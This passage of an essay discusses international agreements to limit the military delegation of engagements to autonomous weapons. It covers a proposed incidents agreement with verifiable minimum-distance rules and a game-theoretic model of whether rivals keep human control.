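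### Narrower agreements

Great powers have already made some promises that require little of them. Horowitz notes that sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration sets out shared norms but isn't legally binding. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. France and Britain have made similar statements.

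The nuclear promise is easier to keep than one about drones or ships' guns, at least for countries confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz expects less secure countries to be less willing to make it. The United States and China can still delegate every engagement below the nuclear level under the promise.

In September 2026, after a summit between Xi and President Donald Trump, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. If the channel covers military accidents, one government could use it to tell the other that an attack was a mistake, though this wouldn't prove that the explanation was true.

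Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The older agreement required the two navies to stay out of each other's way and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. The new one would encourage states to share information about autonomous systems, especially when deploying them. He expects it to work best in peacetime, and says the original reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly".

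Such an agreement could include rules that each side can check with its own radar, such as a minimum distance between forces. If the two groups of uncrewed boats in the earlier example had stayed ten kilometres apart instead of two, a missile would have taken 33 seconds to arrive rather than under seven, which might have let a person look at the suspicious flash before anything fired. Each side would notice within minutes if the other came too close, whereas a secret change to a boat's software might take years to discover. Checking the distance would also reveal no secrets, so the rule largely avoids the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

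Altmann and Sauer consider a more ambitious deal in which the leading powers would keep their swarms from interacting and ban autonomous attacks on targets such as nuclear weapons. They doubt that any state with autonomous weapons would accept the loss of military capability. That objection is strong against a rule that also applies in war, but weaker against a peacetime minimum distance, which would reduce a navy's surveillance somewhat but leave its weapons intact.

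States may still hesitate to share information. Horowitz warns that sharing could expose a state's capabilities or help a rival make its AI more reliable, and therefore more effective. He suggests starting with techniques that improve safety without improving performance. The locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons do this, but he says it's unclear how it would work for AI.

An incidents agreement can also make delegation more attractive. In the four-case model, it reduces *e*, the added danger when both sides delegate. Suppose it removed that danger from the prisoner's dilemma above. Each side would then lose 1 a year under mutual delegation instead of 3, so two sides that had already delegated would be better off. But retaliation would also hurt a cheat less, so two sides still keeping human control would need to give next year a weight of 0.75, instead of 0.50, to continue.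 Rivals who have not yet delegated therefore have reason to agree on limits before they agree on how to make delegation safer. Those who have already delegated shouldn't wait for limits before agreeing to keep their boats apart.
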